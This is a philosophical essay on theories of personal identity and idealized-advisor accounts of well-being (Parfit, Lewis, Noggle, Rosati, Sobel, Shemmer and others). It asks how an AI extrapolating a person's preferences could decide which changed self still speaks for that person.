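David Lewis tried to keep both the common belief that identity matters and Parfit's claim that Relation R does. On his view, a person is a series of momentary stages spread out over time, and two people can share some of their stages. Gilmore, in *Homunculi are people too!*, compares such people to roads that run together for a while and then fork. Two people were therefore in Fred's chair from the start, and the operation separates them rather than turning one person into two. Lewis holds that two stages belong to the same person exactly when Relation R holds between them, so he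 thinks nobody has to choose between R and identity.

Oddly, this view implies that the number of people in a chair today depends on what surgeons do next year. Parfit makes a more serious objection in his reply to Lewis. Suppose that one of the two people, Lefty, dies soon after the operation, while the other, Righty, lives for decades. Before the operation, the stage they share has Relation R to Righty's old age. If R is what matters, Lefty has what matters then. But Lefty will have no old age, because those later stages belong only to Righty.

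Lewis answered that before the operation the two share every thought, so Lefty can't privately wish for his own survival. They share one wish, which at its simplest is that at least one of them survives, and Righty's survival fulfills it. This makes Lewis's view consistent, but it also means that Lefty gets what he wanted even though he dies and someone else lives, which is close to what Parfit was arguing.

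### Johnston's defense of ordinary concern

Mark Johnston objects to a different part of the argument. He thinks it is reasonable to care about ourselves, our friends and our families as particular individuals, and that this concern does not need a metaphysical theory to support it. If Fred were about to divide, he might sensibly extend his self-concern to both resulting men. But that response to a very strange situation would not show that he had been wrong to care about his own survival in ordinary life.

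Johnston also attacks the inference from "identity just consists in R" to "only R can matter." If physicalism is true, everything we value consists in the movements of particles. Nobody cares about those movements for their own sake, so by the same reasoning nothing would matter. Johnston concludes that the underlying facts can get their importance from what they constitute.

In *Never forget where you came from*, course notes on Parfit, Moore and Gottlieb raise a related doubt: identity might be a biological fact that holds up well across realistic lives, so why must a theory of rational concern also cover science fiction? The question is fair when the subject is saving for retirement, but it is less reassuring for extrapolation, because a Fred who has gained vast knowledge and fifty years of simulated growth in an afternoon is much closer to Parfit's cases than to an ordinary life. Even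 if Johnston is right about ordinary concern, his own treatment of fission allows that concern may have to depart from identity in strange enough circumstances.

### Reasons to care about one's future

If a person's survival consists only in Relation R, it is not obvious why anyone should be especially concerned about their own future. According to what Parfit calls the Extreme Claim, we would have no reason to be. John Perry comes close to this view. He thinks a person has some reason to prevent anyone's pain tomorrow, but gains no further reason on learning that the pain will be their own, unless it will interfere with their present projects. According to the Moderate Claim, Relation R gives us a reason for special concern.

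Parfit (1982) first argued that the Extreme Claim was too strong. Without connections of memory and intention we could not act, plan or even think, so these connections must have some importance. In his 1984 book he called this a bad reply, because Swinburne could agree that the connections are very important to someone who survives and still deny that they give anyone a reason for concern when the further fact is missing. Parfit came to think that the Extreme Claim and the Moderate Claim were both defensible, and that he had no argument to refute either. He reported that his concern for his own future had weakened, but that he would still be greatly distressed to learn that he would soon be in great pain.

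The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the Moderate Claim as more natural. Identity is R plus uniqueness, and fission suggests that uniqueness is trivial, so R must have been what justified our concern. This argument will persuade anyone who already accepts reductionism, but not someone who thinks that only a further fact could have justified concern. Hummel also rejects the Extreme Claim, arguing that we keep up our plans and hopes because of the ways we relate to our future selves, not because one of them will be us.

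If an AI appeals to Fred's self-interest when it asks him to accept the wishes of a wiser later self, it needs something like the Moderate Claim to be true. If the Extreme Claim is true, the fact that the wiser man will be Fred gives Fred no special reason to care whether that man gets what he wants. Fred could still have a reason to take the man's advice, as he might take a doctor's.

### Fourteen small steps

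A simple calculation shows that a person can remain psychologically continuous with an earlier self while keeping few direct connections to it. Suppose an AI extrapolates Fred in steps, adding a little knowledge or reflection each time. Fred begins with 1,000 direct connections from one day to the next, which we assume is the usual number for people, so strong connectedness requires half that number, or 500. At each step he keeps 95% of what he had at the step before and gains enough new features to replace what he lost. After *n* steps, he therefore has 1,000 × 0.95ⁿ of his original connections left.

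| Step | Original connections left | Connections with the step before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 950 |
| 5 | 774 | 950 |
| 13 | 513 | 950 |
| 14 | 488 | 950 |
| 50 | 77 | 950 |
| 100 | 6 | 950 |

Each version of Fred has 950 connections to the one before it, and 500 would be enough for strong connectedness. The Fred of step 100 is therefore psychologically continuous with the original Fred. If no one else is, and the cause is acceptable, he is Fred by Parfit's criterion. Yet he has only six of the original thousand connections, and two people with so little in common would not normally think of themselves as alike, let alone as one person.

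There is little reason to put a boundary at step 14, where the original connections fall below half. That step removes only about 26 of them, while the first removed 50. If the size of the loss decided when Fred ceased to exist, the first step would be the best candidate, and nobody would say that he ceased to exist then. The choice of one half is also arbitrary. A threshold of 60% would put the boundary at step 10, and one of 40% at step 18. Parfit uses his threshold to decide which links are strong enough to form a chain, and he never treats it as a test of whether a distant self is still the same person. He says that he is not strongly connected to himself twenty years ago, but that he is the same person.

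More cautious steps would only delay the result. If each step kept 99% of the remaining connections, fewer than half of the original ones would be left after step 69. The example also simplifies Fred's mind by counting every connection equally, when losing his love for his children would matter far more to him than losing fifty memories of lunch.

### Measuring what remains of Fred

Continuity alone is too weak a limit for an AI to use, because enough small steps could take an extrapolation almost anywhere. Parfit imagines people with everlasting bodies whose memories, plans and traits last about five hundred years. Each is continuous with all their earlier selves. But if one of them said they had once explored the Himalayas, the listener could not assume that the speaker remembered it or had anything like the explorer's character. Similarly, an AI that ran a model of Fred through several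 thousand years of reflection could produce someone who was continuous with Fred but might not remember his life or resemble him in character.

Parfit also argues that hardly anyone cares about continuity alone. You could stop loving everyone you now love without any break in continuity. You could also lose every memory of your life up to today, as long as each day you remembered the day before. Either prospect would horrify most people, because they want particular connections to last.

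Connectedness is therefore the better thing to measure, and an AI could track it alongside Yudkowsky's spread, muddle and distance. But more connectedness would not always be better. Parfit imagines that hypnosis rids him of his untidiness, his laziness, his fear of flying, his addiction to nicotine and all his memories of a wretched life. He would be glad of the change, even though he would lose many connections. He contrasts this with a man whose life has meaning only because of socialism and the music of Wagner. If that man merged with a conservative who hated Wagner, the result would be a tone-deaf floating voter, and the man might reasonably regard this as nearly as bad as death. The value of a later self to Fred depends both on how closely they are connected and on what Fred thinks of the features that change. He hopes to lose his hatred of Steve, even though losing it would weaken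 the connection.

For the same reason, an AI should not simply multiply the weight of an extrapolated wish by the percentage of connections that remain. Parfit rejects as too crude the idea that half the usual connectedness is half as good as survival. A designer could still set a cutoff for practical purposes, as a country sets a voting age. But the wishes would not stop being Fred's at that point, and a wish just inside the cutoff would have hardly any better claim than one just outside. It would make more sense to require stronger evidence, or more of Fred's present agreement, as fewer connections remain. That would not address the separate worry that many acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable change.

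Speaking of "another self" can hide this gradual change. Parfit finds it natural to say of one's distant past, "It was not I who did that, but an earlier self." He compares this to dividing a country's history into medieval and Tudor England. He warns against taking this way of speaking too literally, and notes that it works only where there is some sharp break. It therefore doesn't suit an extrapolation in small steps, which has no such break.

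On the psychological view, a software model is also more likely to count as more than evidence about Fred. If Relation R can have any cause, a sufficiently detailed emulation of Fred's mind might have that relation to him. Parfit's Replicas have ordinary brains, so his argument leaves open whether software could have a psychology at all. A rough model that only predicts Fred's answers would not qualify, because it has none of his memories or intentions.

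Even with a perfect emulation, the AI would face a Branch-Line Case. Fred would still be alive while the emulation went through its fifty years of growth, and by evening the two might disagree. Both would be continuous with the Fred who started the program that morning, but the living Fred would almost certainly be more strongly connected to him. Anyone who thinks the emulation's wishes should override the living Fred's needs a reason other than that the emulation is Fred, such as its greater knowledge or its having become what Fred hoped to be.

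## Views on which a person's own concerns settle who they are

Several philosophers think that Fred's own concerns help to settle which connections between him and a later self matter most, which we can't learn by counting the connections. They point to the story he tells about his life, the futures he cares about as his own, or the values he has built his life around. If they are right, an AI that extrapolates Fred's preferences could use his own concerns to set the limits of the extrapolation.

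### The story of a life

Marya Schechtman argued in 1996 that responsibility and self-concern depend less on numerical identity than on which actions, experiences and traits are truly someone's own. People wonder about much the same thing during an identity crisis. On her narrative account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, an experience is a person's own if it fits correctly into the story they tell about their life. They can look forward to a future experience if it will continue that story coherently and accurately, and they are responsible for a past action if it flowed from their central values and beliefs.

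Critics point out that people can have well-unified minds without telling any story, and that many of the stories people tell about themselves are false. If we correct a false story against the facts, the facts seem to unify the life, and the story is only a description of them. A more serious problem is that Fred can gather experiences into a story only if one continuing subject had them, so the account needs a separate theory of numerical identity.

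Schechtman's later view, from 2014, also draws on how other people treat someone. A mother may remember her son kicking before he was born, and may visit him every day if he falls into a vegetative state, though he could not tell either part of that story himself. Schechtman now holds that the son persists as long as he is living the same human life, which includes having others name him, dress him and sing to him. This view covers infants and people with dementia, but it hardly limits how an AI may change Fred's values.

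Her original account suggests a stricter test, in which Fred must be able to tell an intelligible story that leads from his present values to the improved ones. Swapping his values for Steve's overnight would fail this test, but a large change that came from argument or experience could pass. But people are good at making sense of whatever has happened to them, and if an AI had slowly manipulated Fred, he might sincerely describe how he had grown wiser. So his story would also have to be accurate, and the present Fred would have to be willing to accept it.

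### Persons as conventions

In *How to be a Conventional Person* (2004), the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Kristie Miller apply a similar idea to survival. They compare persons to nations. A nation consists of a territory, some people and certain conventions, and without the conventions only the land and the people would remain. Similarly, they think a conscious human organism with no plans and no concern for its own future would not be a person.

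"Conventions" here means practices such as anticipating one's future and blaming oneself for one's past. Some of these may be hard-wired, and people care about them far more than about which side of the road to drive on. We rarely notice them because they agree in ordinary life. They leave the question of identity open only in cases like teletransportation, where the mind continues but the body does not.

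Merricks, in *Realism about Personal Identity Over Time*, finds this hard to take seriously and asks who "honestly fears death by paradigm shift". Braddon-Mitchell and Miller reply that an announcement alone could not end anyone. If a law declared that brown-haired people were not persons, they would carry on as before. They would cease to be persons only if they somehow lost their own plans and self-regard, which would take a long time. Kovacs, in *Diachronic Self-making*, defends a weaker version, on which a person's attitudes about himself determine only which of several overlapping things his word "I" refers to, not how long anything lasts.

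In a later paper, *Conativism about Personal Identity*, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller argue that personal identity depends mainly on the individual's own desires. They propose that two phases of a life belong to the same person when a suitable relation, such as bodily or psychological continuity, holds between them and at least one of the phases cares about that relation in the right way. Martha cares about psychological continuity and expects to survive teletransportation, while Phyllida cares about her body and expects to die. They agree about everything that happens in the machine, and on this view each is right about herself. Neither can change the answer at will, because people don't choose their deepest desires.

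On this view, Fred's attitudes would help determine whether an emulation of his mind was Fred. But they might not protect his values. If Fred cared only about bodily continuity, as Phyllida does, he would still be himself after an AI brainwashed him. To rule that out, we need to know which of his concerns the AI must not change.

### Noggle's slippery slope

In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Noggle (1999) starts from the theory that a person's well-being is getting what they want. The theory explains why a person's well-being matters to them. But it is plausible only if it allows for mistaken desires, and once we start correcting desires, it is hard to stop correcting them.

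Someone who wants a wrench only because they wrongly think it will do the job gains nothing by getting it. Cathy would love a cat but wrongly believes she is allergic, so the theory has to count what she would want without her false belief. Dave is lonely, and it has never occurred to him that a cat would be good company. To cover his case, the theory must also count what he would want with full information.

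Even full information may not be enough. You might believe friends who say that opera would enrich your life, but not want to go until you have heard some or learned how to listen to it. Character can also limit what people want. A shy person may not want a career in comedy, even though they would love it if they were bolder.

The theory now needs a way to determine which character traits are the right ones. A belief is correct if it is true, but there is no such test for a trait. Noggle might want a life of meditation if he became more spiritual, or leave philosophy for an MBA if he became more worldly. Calling either character correct would assume an answer to what is good for him, which the theory is supposed to explain. The only neutral judge would be an almost godlike observer who had considered every option from the standpoint of every person Noggle could become, including a Jesuit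 monk and a neo-Nazi.

Mark Johnston thinks a reasonable person could respond to such an observer's wishes with "So what?" A defender might reply that the observer is only a vivid way to describe combining the preferences you would have under various conditions. Noggle answers that these would still be the preferences of imaginary people quite unlike you.

He also considers going back to actual desires. Dave already wants companionship, and a cat would provide it, so perhaps we needn't imagine him wanting a cat. But if anything that amounts to satisfying an actual desire counts as good for someone, the theory faces the strange cases again. Someone with modest political ambitions could fulfill them by converting to extreme racism and rising through the Ku Klux Klan, and the theory would count this as good for them.

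Noggle blames the slide on a false comparison between desire and belief. We can look for truth by setting aside whatever is peculiar to one person's point of view, because what is true for one person is true for everyone. But what makes your life go well may do nothing for mine, so a theory of your well-being can't set aside everything peculiar to you.

### The web of self

In Noggle's solution, the aim of correcting someone's desires is to bring their particular wants into line with what they care about most, not to detect what is valuable.

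Noggle pictures a mind as a web. The values, projects and convictions that support most of the rest, such as loyalty, raising a family or a religious faith, are at the center. Whims and everyday beliefs are at the edge and can change without disturbing the center. A change preserves a person's "integrity" if it keeps the central concerns that make up their self. Noggle distinguishes this from numerical identity. He says he could become a neo-Nazi and still be the same physical individual, but he could not now identify with that man or care about his preferences.

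An idealization should therefore correct only the edge. This also limits it to questions we can answer. Noggle compares asking what he himself would want as a neo-Nazi to asking what he would want after a lobotomy, since we can't be sure which parts of him would be left.

Yudkowsky's example of Fred illustrates the theory. Fred hates Steve and wants to kill him, but gives a nobler reason. Suppose that Fred has built much of his life on the belief that hatred never justifies killing, and that his hatred supports little except this plan. The belief, unlike the plan, is then central. An AI that followed Noggle would correct Fred's mistake about his own motive, and he would no longer want to kill Steve. Yudkowsky reaches the same result from Fred's hope of becoming someone who hates nobody.

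Suppose instead that Fred has spent twenty years pursuing Steve, and has chosen his job, friends and home for that purpose. Noggle thinks that central desires make up the self even when they conflict with a person's wishes about what to desire. Fred's hope of losing his hatred might then count for less than the hatred itself, and removing the hatred would partly change who he is.

Noggle discusses a milder conflict, which he takes from Connie Rosati, a leading critic of ideal advisor theories. Randy has organized his life around Ayn Rand's philosophy of selfishness, but he also longs for friends, and living by his principles keeps driving people away. If both concerns are central, asking what would be good for Randy as he is won't tell him which to give up. Noggle compares this choice to deciding which game to play, rather than which move to make in chess. Randy can still use the rest of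 his central values to decide. But there is no sharp line between central and peripheral concerns, so questions about well-being gradually turn into questions about what kind of person to be. Noggle thinks we answer questions of this second kind partly by moral ideals.

For an AI, this is a better guide than a count of connections, because it protects Fred's love for his children more than his memories of lunch. It works less well when a central belief is false. Noggle counts some scientific claims among the convictions that people build their lives on. If Fred had built his life on a mistaken theory of nutrition, an AI that left the theory alone could help him make himself ill. The AI could appeal to his equally central desire to be healthy, but then Fred would be in Randy's position.

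### Which changes people think make someone different

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, ran five online studies with American participants to find out which parts of the mind people treat as most important to identity. In the first, participants read about Jim, an accountant who received new brain tissue after a car crash. In different versions, he either woke up unchanged or had lost his ability to recognize objects, his memories, all his desires or his moral conscience. Participants then rated the statement that the patient was still Jim from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement). The average rating was 2.3 when nothing had changed and 2.7 when he could not recognize objects.

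Other participants imagined a pill that removes a single trait, a soul that moves into a new body, or a friend they had not seen for 40 years. In all four studies, moral change had the largest effect:

| Story | Participants | What a higher score means | Moral traits | Memories | Desires and preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain surgery | 148 | Less agreement that he is still Jim (1–7) | 4.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
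| Pill | 209 | More change to the person (0–100%) | 60.7 | 39.2 | 40.4 |
| Soul in a new body | 318 | Trait more likely to move with the soul (1–7) | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Old friend | 79 | More change to the true self (0–100%) | 62.3 | 36.1 | 31.1 |

In the remaining study, 118 people chose which of two traits was more likely to survive reincarnation. They picked honesty in 89% of the trials that included it and messiness in 6% of the trials that included it.

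Memories mattered mainly when they involved other people. Participants judged that losing the ability to recognize loved ones would change a person by 69% on average, compared with 19% for celebrities. They also thought that curing someone's nearsightedness would change them more than erasing their memories of commuting.

These results are reassuring about small corrections to Fred's tastes, but less so about making him more like the person he wishes he were, because participants also treated moral improvement as a large change. They rated an old friend who had become generous as having changed by 61%, compared with 71% for one who had become cruel.

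The basic pattern seems reliable. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt, by Feldman and Wong in 2025, to repeat the work in *The essential moral self*, and records it as successful. But *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that the preference for moral traits shrinks or disappears among people who score higher on a measure of psychopathic traits.

### What these judgments show about identity

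In 2018 the psychologists Starmans and Bloom objected that research on the moral self had confused similarity with numerical identity. People often say "she's not the same person" about a friend back from a semester abroad without meaning that the friend has ceased to exist. De Freitas and co-authors replied the same year that the simplest reading of the findings is that people think moral goodness defines the person, so that without it the person is gone.

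Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues, in *One—But Not the Same*, tested this by asking 183 participants how many people, apart from the doctors, were described in a lightly reworded version of Jim's story. They also asked whether the patient was still Jim and whether he was born in Chicago, where Jim grew up. As before, people were least willing to say that the patient was still Jim when he had no conscience, although the difference from the memory-loss version was no longer statistically significant. Yet 93% of those who read about the missing conscience counted one person, compared with 91% for memory loss and 86% when nothing had changed. Nearly everyone agreed that the patient was born in Chicago. These figures leave out 12 participants who counted three or more people, but including them did not change the result.

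In their other experiment, a man called Phineas changed after an accident, either from kind to cruel or from cruel to kind. Participants were more willing to call him a different person when he had become cruel, but about 92% counted only one person, whichever way he had changed.

This is strong evidence that most people in the earlier studies were not saying that Jim had ceased to exist. They may have meant that he was no longer the man his friends knew. Urminsky and Bartels observe that someone can say "I lost my grandmother a long time ago" and "I visited my grandmother today" without sensing a contradiction. In *Identity Is Essentially Moral*, Strohminger (2018) suggests that our sense of identity serves mainly to track moral agents, and only secondarily to tell individuals apart.

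No survey can show that animalism or Parfit's view is false, because most people could be wrong about what survival consists in. The results would count for more if conventionalists were right that human practices partly make us who we are. Even then, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller would look to Fred's attitudes toward his own future, but the participants were judging someone else. Strohminger and Nichols suspect that memories and preferences may matter more to us in our own case. They also cite evidence that people's own moral beliefs affect whether they attribute a moral change to someone's true self. An AI that relied on popular opinion about Fred's true self could give him other people's values.

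### Preferences about oneself in AI proposals

Stuart Armstrong's research agenda for working out a person's preferences gives weight to the person's preferences about their own identity. If Fred wishes to remain a loyal friend, for example, that wish could help decide which version of Fred an AI should consult, instead of being one more wish for the AI to satisfy. The right weight is hard to choose, because too little could let Fred's many everyday wishes outweigh the few that make him who he is, and too much might keep him from ever outgrowing the self-image he had at twenty.

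Tamsin Leake drops continuous identity in *existential self-determination*. Leake divides lives into momentary minds, or "moral-patient-instants", and has an AI work out which ones should exist next. Leake's present self wants something like a future Leake to exist, and wants other minds to have as much say about their own successors. The AI would weigh all these wishes against one another and against the resources they would require, such as computing power. A continuing person is then a series of minds that generally want later members of the series to exist. Leake adds that the AI should probably create only minds that would consent in retrospect to having been created.

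This proposal does not require anyone to decide whether an improved Fred is still Fred. The consent condition gives him little protection, though, because an AI could create a successor who was delighted with everything. His protection has to come from what he wants now, and Leake admits that it is unclear how to determine a mind's values about its successors. Leake also accepts that the scheme leaves out concerns about anything other than minds and their experiences. It could count a wish for everyone to see a green Moon, but not a wish for the Moon itself to be green or for a forest to outlast everyone who might see it.

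### Whose concerns to start from

If Fred's concerns determine who he is, we seem to need to know who Fred is before we can find out what his concerns are. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller discuss a historical version of this circularity. People create conventions, so it is unclear how conventions could have created the first people. They answer that simpler practices came first. Apes plausibly have some regard for their own futures, and squirrels store nuts for the winter. Personhood could have developed gradually from habits like these.

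That explains how persons came to exist, but an AI also has to choose which self to consult. Fred at twenty and Fred at sixty might disagree about which changes they could survive. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller accept that facts about who the person is hold only relative to one phase of a life and its attitudes. An AI could therefore start with the man who is giving it instructions, identify him in the ordinary way as a living human being, and then use his concerns to decide how far the extrapolation may go. This avoids the circle only because the AI has already identified him by something other than his concerns.

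In their later paper, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller hold that a relation can make someone the same person only if the person could still care about it in the right way after reflection and with the relevant knowledge. This brings back a smaller circularity, because we would have to do some extrapolating before we could learn which extrapolated selves are Fred. Noggle avoids this by starting from Fred's actual central concerns, but he has to accept any mistakes they contain.

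### Wanting to become someone else

Suppose Fred's deepest wish is to stop being the person he is. He might be a gang member who wants to leave his whole way of life behind, or he might follow a form of Zen Buddhism that aims, on some readings, to dissolve the "I". An AI that protected Fred's central concerns would have to protect this wish, but fulfilling it would destroy the self that the AI was protecting. If the AI refused, it would keep Fred as he is against his deepest wish.

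Noggle can handle the usual cases, in which only part of the center is in question. If the gang member wants to leave the gang because he loves his daughter, that love will survive the change, and he can judge his new life by it. He will have nothing left to judge by if he wants to replace the whole center. Noggle would class that as a choice about what self to be, which his theory of well-being does not try to settle.

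Braddon-Mitchell and Miller could deny that the change threatens Fred's identity. If he looks forward to the new man's experiences as his own, and a relation he cares about connects the two, then by his own standards he will be that man. This view may be too permissive, since hoping to become a better man is different from hoping to be replaced by one, and Fred might not know which he feels. Leake's proposal doesn't distinguish these hopes, because Fred's present values could favor the same successor in either case.

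An AI advisor that spoke as the person Fred hopes to become would need to find out whether Fred expects to be that person or would rather not exist. In the first case, it can help him change. In the second, it should treat the wish as a sign of distress before treating it as an instruction.

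## Whether an idealized self can speak for the actual person

Even if an AI could work out exactly what Fred would want with all the relevant information, Fred could still ask why he should go along with it. Connie Rosati raised this question in a 1995 paper on theories like Railton's, which define a person's good as what a fully informed version of them would want for the actual person. She argued that a person might have no reason to care what this informed self wants, and that a self able to appreciate every life open to that person might have no personality left on which to base a preference among them.

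### Why Fred might not listen

Rosati thinks that a person's good must connect with something they care about. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her idealized self must empathize with her friends to grasp how much this hurts them. But if the woman has no empathy, her idealized self's wish that she keep quiet may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them who is obsessed with chocolate wants it.

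The argument depends on a form of internalism, the view that a person's good must be able to motivate them. As Shemmer (2011) explains it in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, learning that his informed self wants something for him should motivate Fred somewhat, even if the thing itself still doesn't appeal to him. But Fred might answer that the informed person isn't really him.

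Rosati herself doubts that this answer is enough. She doesn't require the advisor to be the same person as Fred in the ordinary sense. If Fred wanted a better-informed view because he was afraid of making a mistake, and the advisor's view addresses that fear, he can treat that view as having authority. She worries more about how the advisor came to be, because becoming fully informed would change Fred so much that he couldn't be sure it hadn't given him traits he would find repugnant.

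A theory of personal identity would not settle whether Fred should listen to his idealized self, because a doctor can give him excellent advice, and his own future self can give him terrible advice if he has become addicted to drugs.

Johnston's "So what?" doesn't depend on any change in the advisor's character. In the passage that Noggle quotes, Johnston adds that a person can say it "without showing any contempt for reason or value". They can coherently think that they have no reason to get into the ideal condition or to bring their evaluations into line with those they would have there.

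Fred has reason to care when the helper tells him where the diamond is, since he asked for box A only to get the diamond. But this doesn't explain why information should matter when someone wants a thing for its own sake. David Enoch argues that anyone who thinks our desires make things good for us has no good reason to correct those desires. He compares desires to a watch. Charging the watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, but if the watch made it noon by pointing to twelve, there would be nothing to correct.

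Sobel (2009) replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that information shows people what their options would really be like. Someone who wants to know which ice cream you like best might have you clear your palate between flavors and taste each one when equally hungry. They can do this without any opinion about which flavor you ought to prefer. Your preference still determines the answer, and the precautions only ensure that you are reacting to the ice cream itself.

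This is a good answer to Johnston when information changes only how Fred sees his options, but it is much less convincing when Fred would have to become someone else to get the information. The woman who criticizes her friends would need a new emotional capacity to see what her advisor sees, which is a larger change than rinsing her mouth.

One way to avoid such changes is to require less information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories on which the advisor knows everything about the person's options. Rosati might accept a theory that asked what someone would want if they knew everything they were capable of knowing. For an AI, this would mean giving its model of Fred only facts that Fred could take in as he is. But then the woman without empathy would never find out how her remarks affect her friends, or at least would never feel it.

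Rosati also objects that full-information theories identify people with their current motives, which may conflict with their ideals. *Troubles with CEV Part1*, a LessWrong post, gives an example. Fred wants a diamond that he knows comes from a war-torn region. He hates bloodshed and wishes he didn't want such diamonds, but he still wants this one, and telling him which box it is in won't resolve that conflict.

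In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among their motives, so an informed advisor can take them into account. That seems right, and Yudkowsky likewise includes what Fred would want if he were more the person he wished he were. Beaulieu also argues that the changes full information brings would be beneficial. But if they are beneficial only by the advisor's standards, Fred has no new reason to accept them. If they must be beneficial by Fred's own standards, full information may not always produce such changes.

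### Advice that Fred could accept

Railton defines Fred's good as what his advisor would want Fred to want in Fred's own circumstances, which already allows for some differences between the two. Shemmer argues that this definition leaves out the standard the advisor should use to choose. John may want his neighbor to clean their shared path more often, but that doesn't make cleaning it good for the neighbor. Similarly, if Fred's advisor wanted leisure for himself and hard labor for Fred, we would think the advisor was perverse. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent doesn't fix this, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory is meant to define.

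Shemmer considers four ways to read Railton's proposal:

1. The advisor wants Fred's desires to change immediately. Suppose Fred is about to drink what he thinks is gin, but it is bitter lemonade, which he dislikes. If his desire for the drink simply vanished, the change would make no sense to him. A reasonable advisor would want such a break in Fred's mind only in an emergency.
2. The advisor imagines that Fred has all the advisor's information. This turns Fred into the advisor, so their interests coincide again and the theory loses the distinction it needed.
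3. The advisor imagines that Fred has heard the advice. Fred could then change his mind for a reason, but the advisor still has no standard for choosing what to advise.
4. The advisor may want Fred to adopt a desire only if it would be reasonable for Fred to adopt it on hearing the advice. Fred, or at least someone he could reasonably trust, must be able to understand the justification.

Shemmer thinks only the fourth reading gives a coherent theory. It works well in the case where Fred's glass contains petrol. The advisor can justify telling Fred not to drink it, because someone can test the liquid and Fred already wants to stay alive.

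The theory is less successful with matters of taste. Suppose Fred has only eaten chocolate ice cream, and his advisor has tried vanilla and prefers it. According to Shemmer, the advisor can't justify recommending vanilla. Tasting it caused the advisor's preference, but didn't show that vanilla was a means to anything Fred already wants. Even if the advisor reported a delight that Fred has felt before and wants to feel again, nobody could check that the two experiences were alike. The advisor's tastes may also change, so they are an unstable basis for saying what is good for Fred.

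Shemmer admits that this conflicts with common sense. In one of his examples, a man in the mood for an action movie sees the latest Bond film and has a terrible time. He would have loved a good drama if he had been in the mood for one. In another, a man hates gay people, but his informed self has spent two weeks stranded on an island with a gay man and thinks the prejudice is keeping him from being happier. If the prejudiced man heard this, he would conclude that the island had driven his informed self mad. Most of us think that each man's life would go better if he wanted what his informed self wants for him, but Shemmer's version of the theory can't support that judgment. He concludes that we must give up either the theory or some of our intuitions about what is good for people.

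The requirement has much in its favor as a rule for an AI. The AI would have to give reasons that Fred, or someone he trusted, could check, instead of relying on the claim that its advice came from Fred's better self.

An AI could also recommend the drama. Shemmer rules out an appeal to enjoyment because he is trying to explain what it is for something to be good for someone, and he thinks the appeal would make his explanation circular. But crazy88 and the co-author distinguish defining a person's good from estimating it, and an AI that only has to estimate Fred's good can assume that enjoying a film is usually better than being miserable. If it had correctly predicted his reactions to fifty other films, he would have good evidence that he would enjoy this one. The prejudiced man is a harder case because he might accept that he would be happier and still not want to be happy in that way.

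### An advisor who has lived every life

You can taste licorice and peach ice cream and choose between them without becoming a different person. Rosati thinks you can't compare very different lives this way. A life of sympathetic attention to others develops sensibilities that a life of "resolute obtuseness" would stifle, and normal people have to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to change to suit each one, and Rosati doubts that such an advisor would have any independent personality with which to choose between them.

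Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* had argued against these theories on similar grounds the year before. In crazy88 and the co-author's account, Sobel assumes that we can judge some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias. The most plausible way around both difficulties is what he calls the amnesia model. The advisor lives one of Fred's possible lives, then loses all memory of it and lives the next one. After the last life, all the memories return and the advisor compares the lives.

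Sobel thinks this fails because remembering a life can be very different from living it. Suppose that Fred's advisor has lived as a monk and as a gambler. When he remembers being a monk, he also remembers the casino, and he may no longer feel what made the prayers worthwhile. He might then compare the two lives wrongly even though his memories are accurate.

The advisor might also go mad when the memories returned. We could stipulate that the advisor stays sane, but Sobel worries that anyone similar enough to Fred to set the standard for his good might be unable to stay sane through the process. In that case there would be no suitable advisor.

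Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that such an advisor is very hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible. Shemmer thinks the objection succeeds against theories that require the advisor to have experienced everything, but that his own version of Railton's theory can avoid it.

crazy88 and the co-author avoid the amnesia model by using a parliament of simulated Freds, each of whom lives only one life. No one has to forget anything, but no member has the experience to compare all the lives either, so each may think too much or too little of some part of their own. The membership also matters. If most of Fred's possible lives would drive him mad, choosing members at random could result in "a vote by the mad". Such flaws might be fatal to a definition of Fred's good. The essay suggests that an estimate could tolerate them if the members together knew enough to produce a good outcome.

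Whether the parliament can tolerate its members' errors depends on the kind of error. If some Freds overrate their lives and others underrate theirs, the errors may largely cancel out. But if nearly all of them prefer the life they are used to, adding more members won't help. A designer would need a way to detect this bias, such as checking the parliament's predictions against how people actually feel after changing careers or moving abroad.

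Yudkowsky, in a comment under crazy88's essay, suggests that an AI could apply a consistent set of values to an abstract model of the experiences Fred might have, so nobody would need to live these lives. This avoids the amnesia problem and the risk of insanity, but Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know how a system could judge conscious experiences without having any. He compares this to modeling how things get wet without modeling any water. If the model became conscious, the AI would have created a new being to advise Fred, and might owe it something.

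The objection about experience is therefore strong against a theory that makes a being with every possible experience the judge of Fred's good. It is weaker against an AI helping him choose between two jobs, because people often make such choices well enough by reading about the work and talking to those who do it.

### The advisor who thinks Fred would be better off dead

Sobel also worries that an ideal advisor, having experienced far greater heights, might see Fred's ordinary life as we would see our own after an accident that caused severe brain damage. The advisor might conclude that Fred would be better off dead, even though his life was going well by any reasonable standard.

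Death can sometimes be in a person's interest, so the possibility that an idealized advisor would recommend it isn't an objection by itself. Sobel objects that the contrast between the person's life and the advisor's own would bias the advisor. crazy88 and the co-author concede that this problem may be as serious for their parliament as for a single advisor.

Yudkowsky replies that the bias looks like an ordinary feature of human psychology. People typically feel a loss about two to two and a half times as strongly as a gain of the same size, so a being used to perfection would see Fred's life as a terrible loss. But such judgments depend on where a person starts from, and experimenters can manipulate them to make someone's preferences circular. To give consistent advice, an AI would have to replace them with judgments about outcomes. It would also keep an accurate model of Fred's reactions,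 so it could predict that a modest improvement would delight him.

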